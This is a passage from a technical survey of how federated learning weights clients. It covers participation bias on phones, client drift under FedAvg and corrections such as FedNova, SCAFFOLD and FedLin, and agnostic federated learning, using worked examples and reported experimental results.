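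Their live tests give indirect evidence about the average effect. For US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, they compared the new models with neural networks trained without differential privacy. Accuracy rose by between 0.11 and 0.40 per cent, and the rate at which users picked a suggestion changed by between −0.39 and +0.19 per cent. The older networks probably used size weights, as the 2018 model did, so the switch to equal weights doesn't seem to have done much harm on average. But the new models were also trained with clipping and noise and pretrained on public web text, so we can't separate the effect of the weights. Light typists could also have gained while heavy ones lost, with little change in the average.

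### Expensive phones and cheap phones

Giving equal weight to each phone in a round doesn't give equal weight to the people who use the keyboard. Mohri and colleagues give an example in which most of the training data comes from expensive phones, and 70 per cent of the people who own them are software engineers or other technical users, compared with 5 per cent of the people who own other phones. If the model is for the general public, and the public is more like the second group, training will fit the model to the wrong people.

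Adding some numbers turns this into a welfare weight. Suppose there are 200,000 expensive phones and 800,000 cheap ones. Over the whole training run, 40 per cent of the expensive phones take part, but only 5 per cent of the cheap ones, because their owners have less reliable wi-fi or less memory. Each phone that takes part does so once, with equal weight. If group g has N_g phones and a participation rate of r_g, its share of the total weight is

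N_g r_g / Σₕ Nₕ rₕ.

The expensive phones supply 80,000 updates and the cheap ones 40,000, so expensive phones have 67 per cent of the weight although they are only 20 per cent of all phones. Technical users have 48 per cent of the weight although they are only 18 per cent of the population. The effect is the same as if the server had included every phone and given each expensive one eight times the weight of each cheap one.

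If technical users always accept the emoji and the others accept it half the time, minimising the loss with these weights gives p = 0.74, while weighting everyone equally gives p = 0.59. The higher p raises the other users' loss from 0.71 to 0.83, even though nobody decided that those users should count for less.

In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues propose measuring this kind of bias by each device's expected rate of contribution, which would be the same for every device in an unbiased system. They also suggest adjusting a device's weight according to how often it has contributed. In the example, the server could give each cheap phone's update eight times the weight of an expensive phone's.

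One problem with this correction is that no weight can help a phone that never takes part. Kairouz and colleagues note that in a large population most devices contribute once or not at all, and suggest grouping similar devices so that those that take part can represent those that don't. That works only if the devices really are similar, and a person whose phone is too old to train on may or may not type much like other people with cheap phones.

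The correction also conflicts with the privacy limit. If some updates count eight times as much as others, the server must add enough noise to hide the largest of them. In the example, it would need 2.4 times as much noise relative to the total weight. Google could clip the cheap phones' updates more tightly, but that would undo some of the correction.

### Google's new system

Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, measured how many phones the older system left out. They trained a Japanese language model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. In that period 35.5 million devices were available, meaning plugged in, on wi-fi and sufficiently charged. Only 8.5 million of them, or 24 per cent, contributed. Another 20.5 million never received work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Phones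 that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be chosen.

The new system moves the training off the phone. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt the data, and only inside protected hardware on Google's servers. Since an upload takes much less work than training, phones rarely fail to finish. The system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

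The server can then decide when to use each upload, without waiting for the phone to be available again. Daly and colleagues use this to spread participation as evenly as possible, which lets them add less noise for the same privacy guarantee. The 3,000 rounds had 19.5 million places, so most uploads would have been used once and about a tenth twice. In the old system, the same number of places went to 8.5 million phones, an average of about 2.3 each.

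This is a large step towards equal influence, although privacy was again the reason for it. It still leaves people out. Most available devices that didn't upload in time had no eligible data, and phones that were never charging and on wi-fi at the same time aren't counted as available. Apple's system has similar conditions and only includes people who opt in. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) lists both the conditions and the opt-in as possible sources of bias.

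Daly and colleagues tested an English keyboard model live, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best new model had a stricter privacy guarantee, with a privacy budget a third the size of the old model's, and produced no clear change in typing speed or in how often people corrected words. The test can't show whether wider participation improved the keyboard for the people it brought in, because the new model also differed in its noise and training schedule, and the results are averages across users. None of Gboard's published live tests compares two keyboards that differ only in how much each user counts, so they don't establish which welfare rule would leave users better off.

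### Hospitals and the patients behind them

In medical consortia, every client can usually join every round, so how the server weights them matters more than which ones are available. The EXAM study had 20 institutions, and the FeTS study of brain tumours had 71 sites.

An average gain across a consortium doesn't show that every member gained. Suppose a shared model raises accuracy by 10 points at 15 hospitals and lowers it by 6 points at 5 others, compared with the models they could train alone. The average gain is 6 points, but a quarter of the hospitals would have done better alone. Results for each hospital would reveal this, but not whether weighting the hospitals differently would have helped those five. To find out, the consortium would have to retrain the model with only the weighting changed. Baykara and colleagues did this for seizure prediction, but with public datasets in place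 of hospitals.

Results for each hospital can also hide differences among patients. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias in federated learning and criticised many of them for treating clients as the ones who deserve fair treatment. When a hospital is the client, the model's errors affect patients and doctors, who don't appear in the formula. Several papers didn't specify whether their methods were meant to be fair to institutions or to individuals. Fewer than 10 per cent tested their methods on data from the intended field, such as medicine, and most divided a standard dataset into artificial clients.

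For example, suppose that at each of two hospitals a model is right for 95 per cent of the patients in a majority group and 50 per cent of those in a minority group. If the minority makes up a tenth of the patients at both, each hospital has an accuracy of 90.5 per cent. Parity between clients would then be perfect, and maximin across hospitals would give the minority's errors no extra weight. Giving one hospital more weight wouldn't help the minority either, because both hospitals have the same mix of patients.

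The hospitals could measure accuracy separately for each patient group and send the server those figures, or treat each group as a separate client. Both options require someone to decide which groups matter and record who belongs to them. Taik and colleagues point out that the server usually can't do this itself, because it has no access to patients' demographic details or their outcomes after the model was used.

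## Client drift: how local training changes whose objective counts

FedAvg minimises the data-weighted sum of client losses when every client takes one gradient step per round. When clients take several steps, each client's copy of the model moves towards that client's own best model before the server averages the copies. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this client drift in *SCAFFOLD*. Drift changes the model that training settles on, so some clients count for more than their stated weights and others for less.

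### Two clients and a growing number of steps

Suppose the model is a single number x, and client i's loss is

fᵢ(x) = ½aᵢ(x − cᵢ)².

The client's ideal point is cᵢ. The curvature aᵢ determines how fast its loss rises as x moves away from cᵢ, so we can read aᵢ as the strength of the client's preference.

The slope of the loss is aᵢ(x − cᵢ), so a gradient step of size s multiplies the distance to the ideal point by 1 − saᵢ. After tᵢ steps, the client's copy has covered a fraction

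kᵢ = 1 − (1 − saᵢ)^tᵢ

of the distance from the shared model to cᵢ. The server then averages the copies with nominal weights pᵢ, which moves the shared model by Σᵢ pᵢkᵢ(cᵢ − x). Training settles where this movement is zero:

x = Σᵢ pᵢkᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢkᵢ.

The stated sum Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ generally has its minimum at a different point, Σᵢ pᵢaᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ. The two points coincide when every client takes one step, because kᵢ is then saᵢ and the s cancels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) derive the same fixed point for quadratic losses with many weights in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*.

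Now let client A have curvature 10 and ideal point 0, and client B curvature 1 and ideal point 1. They have equal nominal weights, and the step size is 0.05. The right-hand column of the table gives the weight on A for which the final model minimizes the weighted sum of the two clients' objectives.

| Local steps per round | Final model | A's loss | B's loss | A's effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
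| 1 | 0.091 | 0.041 | 0.413 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.066 | 0.392 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.189 | 0.179 | 0.329 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.411 | 0.254 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.480 | 1.152 | 0.135 | 10% |
| Unlimited | 0.500 | 1.250 | 0.125 | 9% |

With one local step, the model is close to A's ideal point, because A loses ten times as much as B from the same deviation. With more steps, A's advantage shrinks, because A's copy covers 97 per cent of the distance to its ideal point in the first five steps and then hardly moves, while B's copy keeps moving towards its own. With unlimited steps, both copies reach their ideal points and the server averages 0 and 1, as it would even if A's curvature were 10,000.

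Karimireddy and colleagues describe the server's model as moving towards the plain average of the clients' best models. According to the formula, this is exactly right only if each client trains until it reaches its own best model. With fewer local steps, FedAvg settles between that average and the utilitarian optimum.

The change makes the result worse by the utilitarian standard, since the average loss rises from 0.227 with one step to 0.688 with unlimited steps. A rule that ignores curvature might still appeal to someone who doubts that losses are comparable between clients, because no client could gain weight by having its loss measured in larger units. But the average of ideal points depends on an equally arbitrary choice of how the model stores its numbers. Suppose one keyboard user accepts an emoji 90 per cent of the time and another accepts it half the time. If the model stores the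 probability itself, averaging their best models gives 0.70. If it stores the log odds, as most classifiers do, the two values are ln 9 and 0, and their average corresponds to a probability of 0.75.

### When steepness comes from stable data

A client can have a steep loss without having much at stake. In *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices*, Niakh (2026) trains a shared weather index for solar farms, whose insurer pays out when the index passes a threshold. Niakh divides each farm's loss by a measure of how unpredictable its finances are, which makes the loss steeper for farms with stable finances. Niakh concludes that FedAvg favours these farms, which least need protection against a badly fitting index, and gives this as a reason to use corrected methods such as FedProx.

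The quadratic example suggests instead that the stable farms' advantage is already part of the stated sum, and that extra local steps reduce it. If A is a stable farm and B an unstable one, a correction that removes all the drift moves the model from 0.287 back to 0.091, which is worse for B. An insurer that wants unstable farms to count for more would have to change the weights in the sum. Niakh's experiments can't settle this, because they report that the total fit improved as the pool grew from 50 German farms to 121, but not which farms gained.

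### Unequal numbers of steps

So far both clients have taken the same number of steps. In practice the numbers often differ, and the resulting distortion remains even when the steps are tiny.

If saᵢtᵢ is much smaller than 1 for every client, then (1 − saᵢ)^tᵢ is approximately 1 − saᵢtᵢ, so kᵢ is approximately saᵢtᵢ. The fixed point becomes

x = Σᵢ pᵢtᵢaᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢtᵢaᵢ,

which minimises Σᵢ pᵢtᵢfᵢ. Curvature counts in full again, but each client's weight is now proportional to pᵢtᵢ instead of pᵢ.

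Wang and colleagues prove a general version that covers neural networks. They assume that the losses are smooth, that the random gradients are right on average and have limited variance, and that the clients' gradients don't differ without bound. FedAvg then converges to a stationary point (a point with zero gradient) of the sum with weights

wᵢ = pᵢtᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼtⱼ.

The theorem requires a small step size, which Wang and colleagues set to √(m/(t̄T)) for m clients, an average of t̄ local steps and T rounds, so longer training runs need smaller steps. The gradient of the stated sum generally stays nonzero however long training continues, and its possible size grows with Σᵢ(pᵢ − wᵢ)²/wᵢ and with how much the clients disagree.

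People usually run FedAvg with a fixed number of passes E and a fixed batch size B, so client i takes about Enᵢ/B steps. Its nominal weight is also proportional to nᵢ, so its effective weight, the product of the two, is proportional to nᵢ². If one client has 90 per cent of the data and another has 10 per cent, their nominal weights are 9 to 1 but their effective weights are 81 to 1.

In the earlier emoji example, this moves the probability from 0.95 to 0.994. For the client that accepts the emoji half the time, the loss rises from 1.52 to 2.55, although its weight in the server's formula is still one tenth.

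Giving clients equal nominal weights removes one of the two factors of nᵢ. With a fixed number of passes and small steps, FedAvg then minimises the data-weighted sum that size weights were meant to minimise. This may be why equal weights often did slightly better in the image experiments.

The small-step result explains less of what Baykara and colleagues found in their seizure-prediction study. Squaring the data shares in that study gives the largest collection about 97 per cent of the effective weight and Helsinki under 1 per cent, which fits Helsinki's poor performance when hospitals were weighted by size. But equal weights barely helped Helsinki, probably because the hospitals trained for too long between averaging rounds for the small-step result to apply.

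Step counts can also depend on hardware. If each round lasts a fixed time, a phone that runs twice as fast takes twice as many steps and gets twice the weight, although its owner has no greater stake in the model. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, widens the gap because gradients from early in the round keep moving the model in later steps. By Wang and colleagues' formula, if each step carries over 90 per cent of the previous one, a client that takes 100 steps gets 22 times the weight of a client with the same amount of data that takes 10.

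### FedNova and FedProx

Wang and colleagues designed FedNova (federated normalised averaging) to remove the factor tᵢ. A round works as follows.

1. Client i takes tᵢ steps from the shared model θ and computes the total change, θᵢ − θ.
2. It divides the change by tᵢ, which gives the average change per step. If it uses momentum, it divides by the total weight that its steps gave to the gradients.
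3. The server averages these normalised changes with the nominal weights pᵢ.
4. The server multiplies the result by Σᵢ pᵢtᵢ, the average number of steps, so that the model still moves about as far as it would under FedAvg.

In the 90:10 example, this returns the effective weights from 81 to 1 to 9 to 1, provided the steps are small.

Wang and colleagues tested FedNova on CIFAR-10, with the images split very unevenly by label among 16 clients. Clients took between 16 and 408 steps per round when each made two passes over its data, and up to 1,020 when the number of passes varied randomly from two to five. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after 100 rounds, averaged over three runs.

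| Passes | Local training | FedAvg | FedNova |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain | 60.7 | 66.3 |
| 2 | With momentum | 65.3 | 73.3 |
| 2 | With FedProx's penalty | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| 2 to 5 | Plain | 64.2 | 73.2 |
| 2 to 5 | With momentum | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| 2 to 5 | With FedProx's penalty | 63.7 | 73.4 |

The gains are large and consistent, so unequal step counts were substantially lowering the score. But the score came from a single test set shared by all clients, so it doesn't show which clients the distortion helped or hurt.

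FedProx, an older method, keeps each client's copy close to the shared model by adding a penalty to the client's loss:

(λ/2)‖θᵢ − θ‖².

With small steps, the effective weights are proportional to pᵢ(1 − (1 − sλ)^tᵢ). Suppose the larger client in the 90:10 example takes 90 steps and the smaller one takes 10. If sλ is 0.05, the ratio of their weights is about 22 to 1, compared with 81 to 1 under FedAvg and 9 to 1 in the stated sum. A larger λ brings the effective weights closer to the stated ones but slows training.

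The penalty also reduces the effect of long local training. In the two-client quadratic example with unlimited local steps, a client covers a fraction aᵢ/(aᵢ + λ) of the distance to its ideal point. With no penalty, the model reaches 0.5 in a single round. With λ = 10, it settles at 0.154 and takes 14 rounds to cover 99 per cent of the distance there. With λ = 100, it settles at 0.098, close to the utilitarian optimum of 0.091, but takes 90 rounds to do so.

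### Fast training and the wrong answer

FedNova makes no difference in the quadratic example when both clients take ten steps. It divides both changes by ten and multiplies their average by ten, which gives the FedAvg update again, so the model still settles at 0.287.

Mitra, Jaafar and colleagues (2021) prove in *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning* that, for quadratic losses and a fixed step size, FedNova and FedProx both behave exactly like gradient descent on a surrogate objective, whose minimum can differ from that of the stated sum of client losses. Their proof uses exact gradients and has every client take part in every round, so neither gradient noise nor missing clients can explain the difference.

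They illustrate it with two clients whose losses are ½(x − 3)² and (x − 50)², the sum of which is lowest at 34.3. Suppose the first client takes two steps per round and the second takes three.

| Step size | FedAvg settles at | FedNova settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| 0.01 | 38.1 | 34.2 |
| Approaching zero | 38.25 | 34.3 |

FedAvg favours the client that takes more local steps, and a smaller step size makes this bias worse. FedNova's remaining error comes from curvature and favours the client with the less curved loss, as in the earlier example. This error disappears as the step size shrinks, so shrinking it during training would lead FedNova to the right answer, but Mitra and colleagues point out that this makes convergence much slower.

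Molly Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, calculates how much accuracy a method has to give up for speed. She considers quadratic losses with curvatures between μ and L, and methods in which every client rescales its gradients by the same function of curvature. She measures speed by a condition number χ, where χ = L/μ is as slow as taking a single local step and χ = 1 allows training to finish in one round. If the clients' gradients at the best model have a root-mean-square size of 1, the smallest worst-case error that any such method can guarantee is

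(L − μχ) / (2μL√χ).

For curvatures between 1 and 10, the error is 0 when χ is 10 and rises to 0.45 when χ is 1. The two-client example is a worst case. At the utilitarian optimum, A's gradient is 0.909 and B's is −0.909, and unlimited local training moves the model by 0.409, which is 0.45 times 0.909.

Ordinary local gradient descent, with small enough steps, and FedProx both reach this bound. So tuning the penalty or the number of steps can't improve the worst case at a given speed. The bound doesn't apply to methods that store corrections between rounds or exchange extra information to cancel the drift. It also doesn't account for the work each client does, so two methods that reach it can require very different amounts of computation.

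### SCAFFOLD's corrections

SCAFFOLD, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced before FedNova, gives each client an estimate of the average gradient across all clients. Client i stores a vector hᵢ, which estimates its own gradient, and the server stores h, the average of the clients' vectors. These vectors, called control variates, can all start at zero. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The server sends the shared model θ and the average h to the clients taking part.
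2. Client i starts from θ and takes K steps. In each step it computes its gradient gᵢ, subtracts hᵢ, adds h, and moves its copy against the result. If hᵢ is a good estimate of gᵢ, the two nearly cancel and the copy moves in the average direction.
3. The client replaces hᵢ with either its gradient at θ or its average gradient over the K steps. The average is cheaper because the client has already computed those gradients.
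4. The client sends back the changes in its model and in hᵢ, and the server uses them to update θ and h.

At the utilitarian optimum in the two-client example, the clients' gradients are 0.909 and −0.909, which average to zero. Once h_A and h_B equal those gradients and h is zero, neither copy moves. Under FedAvg, the clients' first steps also cancel, but A's gradient then shrinks quickly as its copy approaches 0, while B's hardly changes. As a result, one round of ten steps moves the shared model from 0.091 to 0.228.

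Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, which they divided among 100 clients, 20 of whom took part in each round. The table gives the number of rounds a simple linear classifier needed to reach 50 per cent accuracy. Training with a single step per round took 317 rounds on the sorted data and 416 on the shuffled data.

| Passes per round | FedAvg, sorted by label | SCAFFOLD, sorted by label | FedAvg, shuffled | SCAFFOLD, shuffled |
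|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 83 | 60 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 6 | 7 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 266 | 4 | 4 |

Extra local training greatly helped both FedAvg and SCAFFOLD when the clients had similar data. On sorted data, where each client had only a few labels, extra passes made FedAvg steadily slower. They also slowed SCAFFOLD, though it never became slower than taking one step per round. FedProx failed to reach the target within 1,000 rounds on the sorted data, but Karimireddy and colleagues fixed its penalty at 1 and note that tuning could improve it. With a small neural network on the same data, SCAFFOLD's best accuracy was 80.1 per cent and FedAvg's was 78.7 per cent.

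SCAFFOLD suits hospitals better than phones. Clients must keep hᵢ between rounds, and a phone that takes part only once never uses what it stored. SCAFFOLD also doubles the communication in each round. In Wang and colleagues' test with two to five passes, it reached 74.7 per cent, against 73.2 for FedNova without momentum. Combining FedNova with momentum and SCAFFOLD's corrections gave 79.2.

Mitra and colleagues' own method, FedLin, uses fresher corrections than SCAFFOLD. Before each round, every client sends its gradient at the current shared model, and the server returns the average. If the model is already optimal, this average is zero and no copy moves, whereas SCAFFOLD's stored corrections can be out of date and push the model away from the optimum. FedLin also gives each client a step size inversely proportional to its number of steps. For strongly convex losses (those that curve upwards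 at least as much as some fixed bowl) and exact gradients, Mitra and colleagues prove that FedLin converges quickly to the minimum of the stated sum, however much the clients differ.

Even with the drift corrected, too many local steps can make training diverge. If we add FedLin's correction to the two-client example and keep the step size at 0.05, ten local steps per round reduce the distance from the optimum by 62 per cent each round. With twenty, the model overshoots and ends each round farther from the optimum than it started. FedLin's guarantee avoids this by using a much smaller step size, but Mitra and colleagues also find simple problems where extra local steps then don't speed up convergence. When clients disagree, much of FedAvg's apparent reduction in communication may come from solving a different problem.

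### Removing the remaining bias

Recent work has mostly refined these corrections. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) shows that SCAFFOLD removes the bias caused by differences between clients but keeps a small bias caused by the randomness of the batches. The leading part of the remaining bias vanishes for quadratic losses. In the paper's tests on linear and logistic regression, with 100 local steps per round and between 10 and 10,000 clients, SCAFFOLD had a lower error than FedAvg in every setting.

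*Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) reduces both kinds of bias with extrapolation, an old technique from numerical analysis. The method trains the model with two step sizes and uses the difference between the results to estimate what would happen as the step size approaches zero. In the two-client example with ten local steps, FedAvg settles at 0.287 with a step size of 0.05 and at 0.192 with half that. Doubling the lower result and subtracting the higher one gives 0.097, close to the correct 0.091. The method needs no stored corrections, but it requires training the model twice.

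FedNova's normalisation is still used for unequal step counts. *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026), for example, presents it as the standard correction. All these methods aim to recover the stated weighted sum, so any unfairness in its weights remains even when they succeed.

### One round and complete local training

If every client trains to completion and the server averages only once, every kᵢ is 1 for the quadratic losses, and the result is Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ, the weighted average of the clients' best models. A client no longer gains weight by taking more steps, and dataset size no longer has a squared effect, but the strength of a client's preference also stops influencing the result. *Why Federated Optimization Fails to Achieve Perfect Fitting?* (2025) uses this weighted average as the reference point for analysing each round of FedAvg.

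People who merge finished models are doing much the same thing. In a technique called task arithmetic, they take N models that were fine-tuned from the same starting model θ₀ and compute

θ₀ + λ Σᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀).

When λ is 1/N, this is the plain average, which is the same as one round of FedAvg with equal weights. Tao and colleagues (2024) develop the connection in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning*. They find that differences in the models' data and training are the main obstacles to merging, and that corrections borrowed from federated learning often improve the merged model.

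If a model is a single number, the average of the clients' ideal points lies between them, so it is Pareto optimal. With more numbers, it may not be. Suppose client A only needs the first of two numbers to be 1, client B only needs the second to be 1, and both start at 0. Their finished models are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5), although (1, 1) would be perfect for both. Further rounds of FedAvg would approach (1, 1), and task arithmetic with λ = 1 reaches it immediately. But if both clients need the same number to be 1, λ = 1 adds their changes and gives 2. The best λ therefore depends on how much the clients' changes overlap.

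A client has some protection if its loss is convex, meaning that the loss at an average of models is never higher than the average of the losses:

fᵢ(Σⱼ pⱼθⱼ) ≤ Σⱼ pⱼfᵢ(θⱼ).

This is a weak guarantee, because the other clients' models may be very bad for client i. Neural networks generally lack even this guarantee. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by u and then by v. If one client's training ends at (u, v) = (1, 1) and another's at (−1, −1), their models make identical predictions. The average is (0, 0), which predicts zero for every input and serves neither client, even though the clients had no conflict.

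A shared starting point can prevent this, as in McMahan and colleagues' experiment with averaged digit-recognition models. Suppose both clients start at (0.5, 0.5), and the best value of the product uv is 1 for the first client and 4 for the second. Gradient descent keeps u and v equal, so with small enough steps the clients finish at (1, 1) and (2, 2). Averaging these gives (1.5, 1.5), with a product of 2.25. This is a compromise, but it is slightly below the midpoint of 2.5, and so closer to the first client's ideal, only because the network multiplies its weights.

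## Agnostic federated learning: minimising the worst client's loss

Corrections for client drift help a server minimise a given weighted sum of losses, but someone still has to choose the weights. Mohri and colleagues proposed agnostic federated learning (AFL) for cases where nobody knows the right weights. AFL is designed to find the model that does best under the least favourable weights. If any weights are possible, this is the maximin rule.

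### An unknown mixture of clients

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh base their argument on uncertainty about who will use the finished model. Minimising the average loss over the pooled examples makes sense if future data resembles the pool, but people whose phones rarely take part in training may still use the model all day.

They therefore assume that future data will come from some mixture of the clients' distributions, with client k supplying a share λₖ. The shares are not negative and add up to 1, but the server knows only that they lie in some set Λ. It chooses the model θ that solves

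minimise over θ the value of max_{λ ∈ Λ} Σₖ λₖfₖ(θ).

Suppose Λ contains every possible mixture (the full simplex). A weighted average of losses cannot exceed the largest loss, and it equals the largest loss when all the weight is on the worst-off client. The inner maximum is therefore maxₖ fₖ(θ), and the server minimises the loss of the worst-off client.

The best model changes if the server can limit the range of possible future use. In the emoji example, the answer is p = 0.5 if client A, which always accepts the emoji, could account for any share of future use. Suppose instead that A's share will be between 40 and 80 per cent. Client B, which accepts the emoji half the time, has the higher loss whenever the model's probability p is above 0.5, so the least favourable mixture gives A the smallest possible share, 40 per cent. The best model for that mixture is p = 0.7.

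Preparing for the worst mixture requires some extra aversion to risk, as well as uncertainty. An uncertain server could instead assign a probability to each possible mixture and minimise the expected loss. Because the loss is linear in λ, this gives an ordinary weighted sum that uses the average value of each λₖ. With no reason to favour any client, the weights would be equal, as in Harsanyi's argument about an observer who could turn out to be anyone. Mohri and colleagues do describe their minimax objective as "more risk-averse", and they suggest a variant that adds the logarithm of each mixture's prior probability to its loss, so that unlikely mixtures matter less.

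Carey and Wu (2025), in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, classify AFL under John Rawls' difference principle because it concentrates on the client with the highest loss. Mohri and colleagues don't mention Rawls, although their "good-intent fairness" applies the same method to protected groups. If the server learned the true mixture, uncertainty would no longer be a reason to use maximin, but the argument from fairness would be unaffected.

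The method treats the labels as correct. If employers in the training data paid women less than equally educated men, a salary model with a low loss for women would predict lower salaries for them. Mohri and colleagues say their approach can reduce bias from the training procedure but not bias in the data.

### Descending on the model and ascending on the weights

Mohri and colleagues treat training as a game between a learner, who chooses the model, and an adversary, who chooses the mixture.

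1. Estimate the gradient of the weighted loss Σₖ λₖfₖ(θ), and move θ a short distance against it.
2. Estimate each client's loss. The gradient with respect to λₖ is simply fₖ(θ), so add a small multiple of fₖ(θ) to λₖ.
3. Replace the new weights with the nearest point in Λ, so that they add up to 1 again.

After the last step, the algorithm returns the average of all the models along the way.

In the emoji example with equal starting weights, the best model is p = 0.75, where A's loss is 0.288 and B's is 0.837. With a weight step of 0.1, A's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.473 and B's rises to 0.527. The best model for these weights is p = 0.736. B's loss stays higher than A's until p falls to 0.5, so weight keeps moving to B until A has none.

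For convex losses, the expected gap between the returned model's worst-case loss and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many steps. If the algorithm estimates the losses from one example from one random client, part of the bound on this gap grows in proportion to the number of clients, so a hundred times as many clients could require 10,000 times as many steps. Drawing an example from every client reduces this problem, but a server can't reach every phone at every step.

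### The 2019 experiments

Mohri and colleagues tested AFL on data divided into two or three groups, which they call domains. They used linear classifiers for the census and clothing data and a small neural network for the text. The table compares AFL with ordinary training on the pooled data. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.

| Dataset and measure | Group | Pooled training | AFL |
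|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, accuracy (%) | People with doctorates | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| | Everyone else | 82.2 | 80.2 |
| | All | 82.1 | 80.1 |
| Clothing images, accuracy (%) | Shirts | 71.2 | 74.5 |
| | Pullovers | 87.8 | 87.6 |
| | T-shirts and tops | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| | All | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| Text, perplexity | Documents | 97.0 | 86.3 |
| | Film dialogue | 62.5 | 78.5 |
| | All | 68.2 | 80.0 |

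AFL improved results for the worst-off group in all three datasets. In the census data, the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Only 413 of the 32,561 people had doctorates. If the table's accuracies held for everyone in the data, AFL would make about 8 fewer errors among people with doctorates and about 660 more among everyone else. A utilitarian would reject that trade-off, but someone committed to maximin would accept it, because maximin doesn't limit how much the better-off can lose as long as they remain better off.

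The clothing result is the only one in which the average improved as well. It is weak evidence about conflicting clients, because each group was a single class of clothing and everyone would agree about which pictures show shirts. The gain in shirt accuracy is also smaller than the reported uncertainty of 6 to 8 points.

### A worst loss caused by chance

A client with little data can appear worst off by chance. Suppose 1,000 phones each hold 20 examples, and the model's true error rate is 10 per cent on every phone. There is a 91 per cent chance that at least one phone will record seven or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 35 per cent. AFL would then put weight on the unluckiest phones and fit the model to their few examples. With 2,000 examples per phone, the highest observed error rate would usually be about 12 per cent.

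Mohri and colleagues measure this danger with a quantity they call skewness. If client k holds mₖ of the m examples, the skewness of a mixture is

s = Σₖ λₖ² / (mₖ/m).

The factor s equals 1 when the mixture matches the clients' data shares, and m/mₖ when all the weight is on client k. The sampling error in the paper's bound on the true loss grows with √(s/m), so m/s acts like an effective sample size. In the census data, the effective size is 32,561 when the clients are weighted as in pooled training, but only 413 when all the weight is on people with doctorates.

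To remedy this, they subtract a penalty, μ(s − 1), from the loss that the adversary maximises. Setting μ = 0 gives plain AFL, and a very large μ returns the weights to the data shares. In the emoji example, if A and B have equal amounts of data, μ = 0.25 gives p = 0.66, between the maximin answer of 0.5 and the utilitarian answer of 0.75.

The penalty protects the model from noise by limiting how much small clients can count. If we ignore the changes to other clients' weights, the penalty for raising a client's weight ten percentage points above its data share is fifty times as large when that share is 1 per cent as when it is 50 per cent. A small client with unusual needs therefore gets less protection than a large one, because the penalty is the same whether its high loss comes from chance in a small sample or from a model that serves it badly.

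### Grouping clients, and a test on real phones

Mohri and colleagues also suggest replacing individual clients with larger groups, such as everyone who shares a native language. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (Ro, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a method for phones. A group can be a set of clients, such as those in one country, or a type of data found on many phones, such as emails or chat messages. Each group can have millions of examples even though each phone has only a few hundred.

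They also redesigned the algorithm, since they estimated that a direct implementation of AFL would take a few hundred thousand rounds. In AgnosticFedAvg, for each group, the server keeps a weight λᵢ and sends the chosen phones a scaling factor, which is λᵢ divided by the group's recent average number of examples per round. Each phone scales its examples by these factors, trains for several local steps as in FedAvg, and returns its model with its loss and example count for each group. The server averages the models, multiplies each λᵢ by e^(γLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the group's average loss and γ sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The server needs only totals across phones, so a cryptographic technique called secure aggregation can hide which group any one phone belongs to.

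Ro and colleagues tested the method on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, on handwriting, and in a live experiment with Spanish keyboards. In the keyboard experiment, they trained on about 1.5 million devices over 3,000 rounds.

| Test and measure | Group | FedAvg | AgnosticFedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, perplexity | Answers | 53.1 | 51.9 |
| | Questions | 43.4 | 52.7 |
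| Spanish keyboards, perplexity | Argentina | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| | Some other Latin American countries | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| | United States | 44.2 | 52.2 |
| Handwriting, accuracy (%) | High-school writers | 82.6 | 85.7 |
| | Census writers | 86.3 | 84.9 |

The handwriting result is a clear success by the maximin standard, because the lower of the two accuracies rose from 82.6 to 84.9 per cent. On Stack Overflow, the higher perplexity fell only from 53.1 to 52.7, while perplexity on questions rose by more than nine points.

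On the Spanish keyboards, the method failed to improve the worst result across groups. The highest perplexity of any group rose from 56.0 under FedAvg to 60.6, and the lowest word-prediction accuracy fell from 10.5 to 9.6 per cent. A server trying to help the worst-off group should therefore have kept the FedAvg model. Ro and colleagues present the result as positive because Argentina, which had the worst perplexity under FedAvg, improved.

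One possible explanation is that the weights overshot. A FedAvg model trained only on Argentinian phones had perplexities of 55.0, 62.2 and 52.8 for the three groups. These are close to AgnosticFedAvg's, which suggests that Argentina ended up with most of the weight. The adversary should have moved weight back once the other Latin American countries became the worst off, but training may have stopped before this had much effect.

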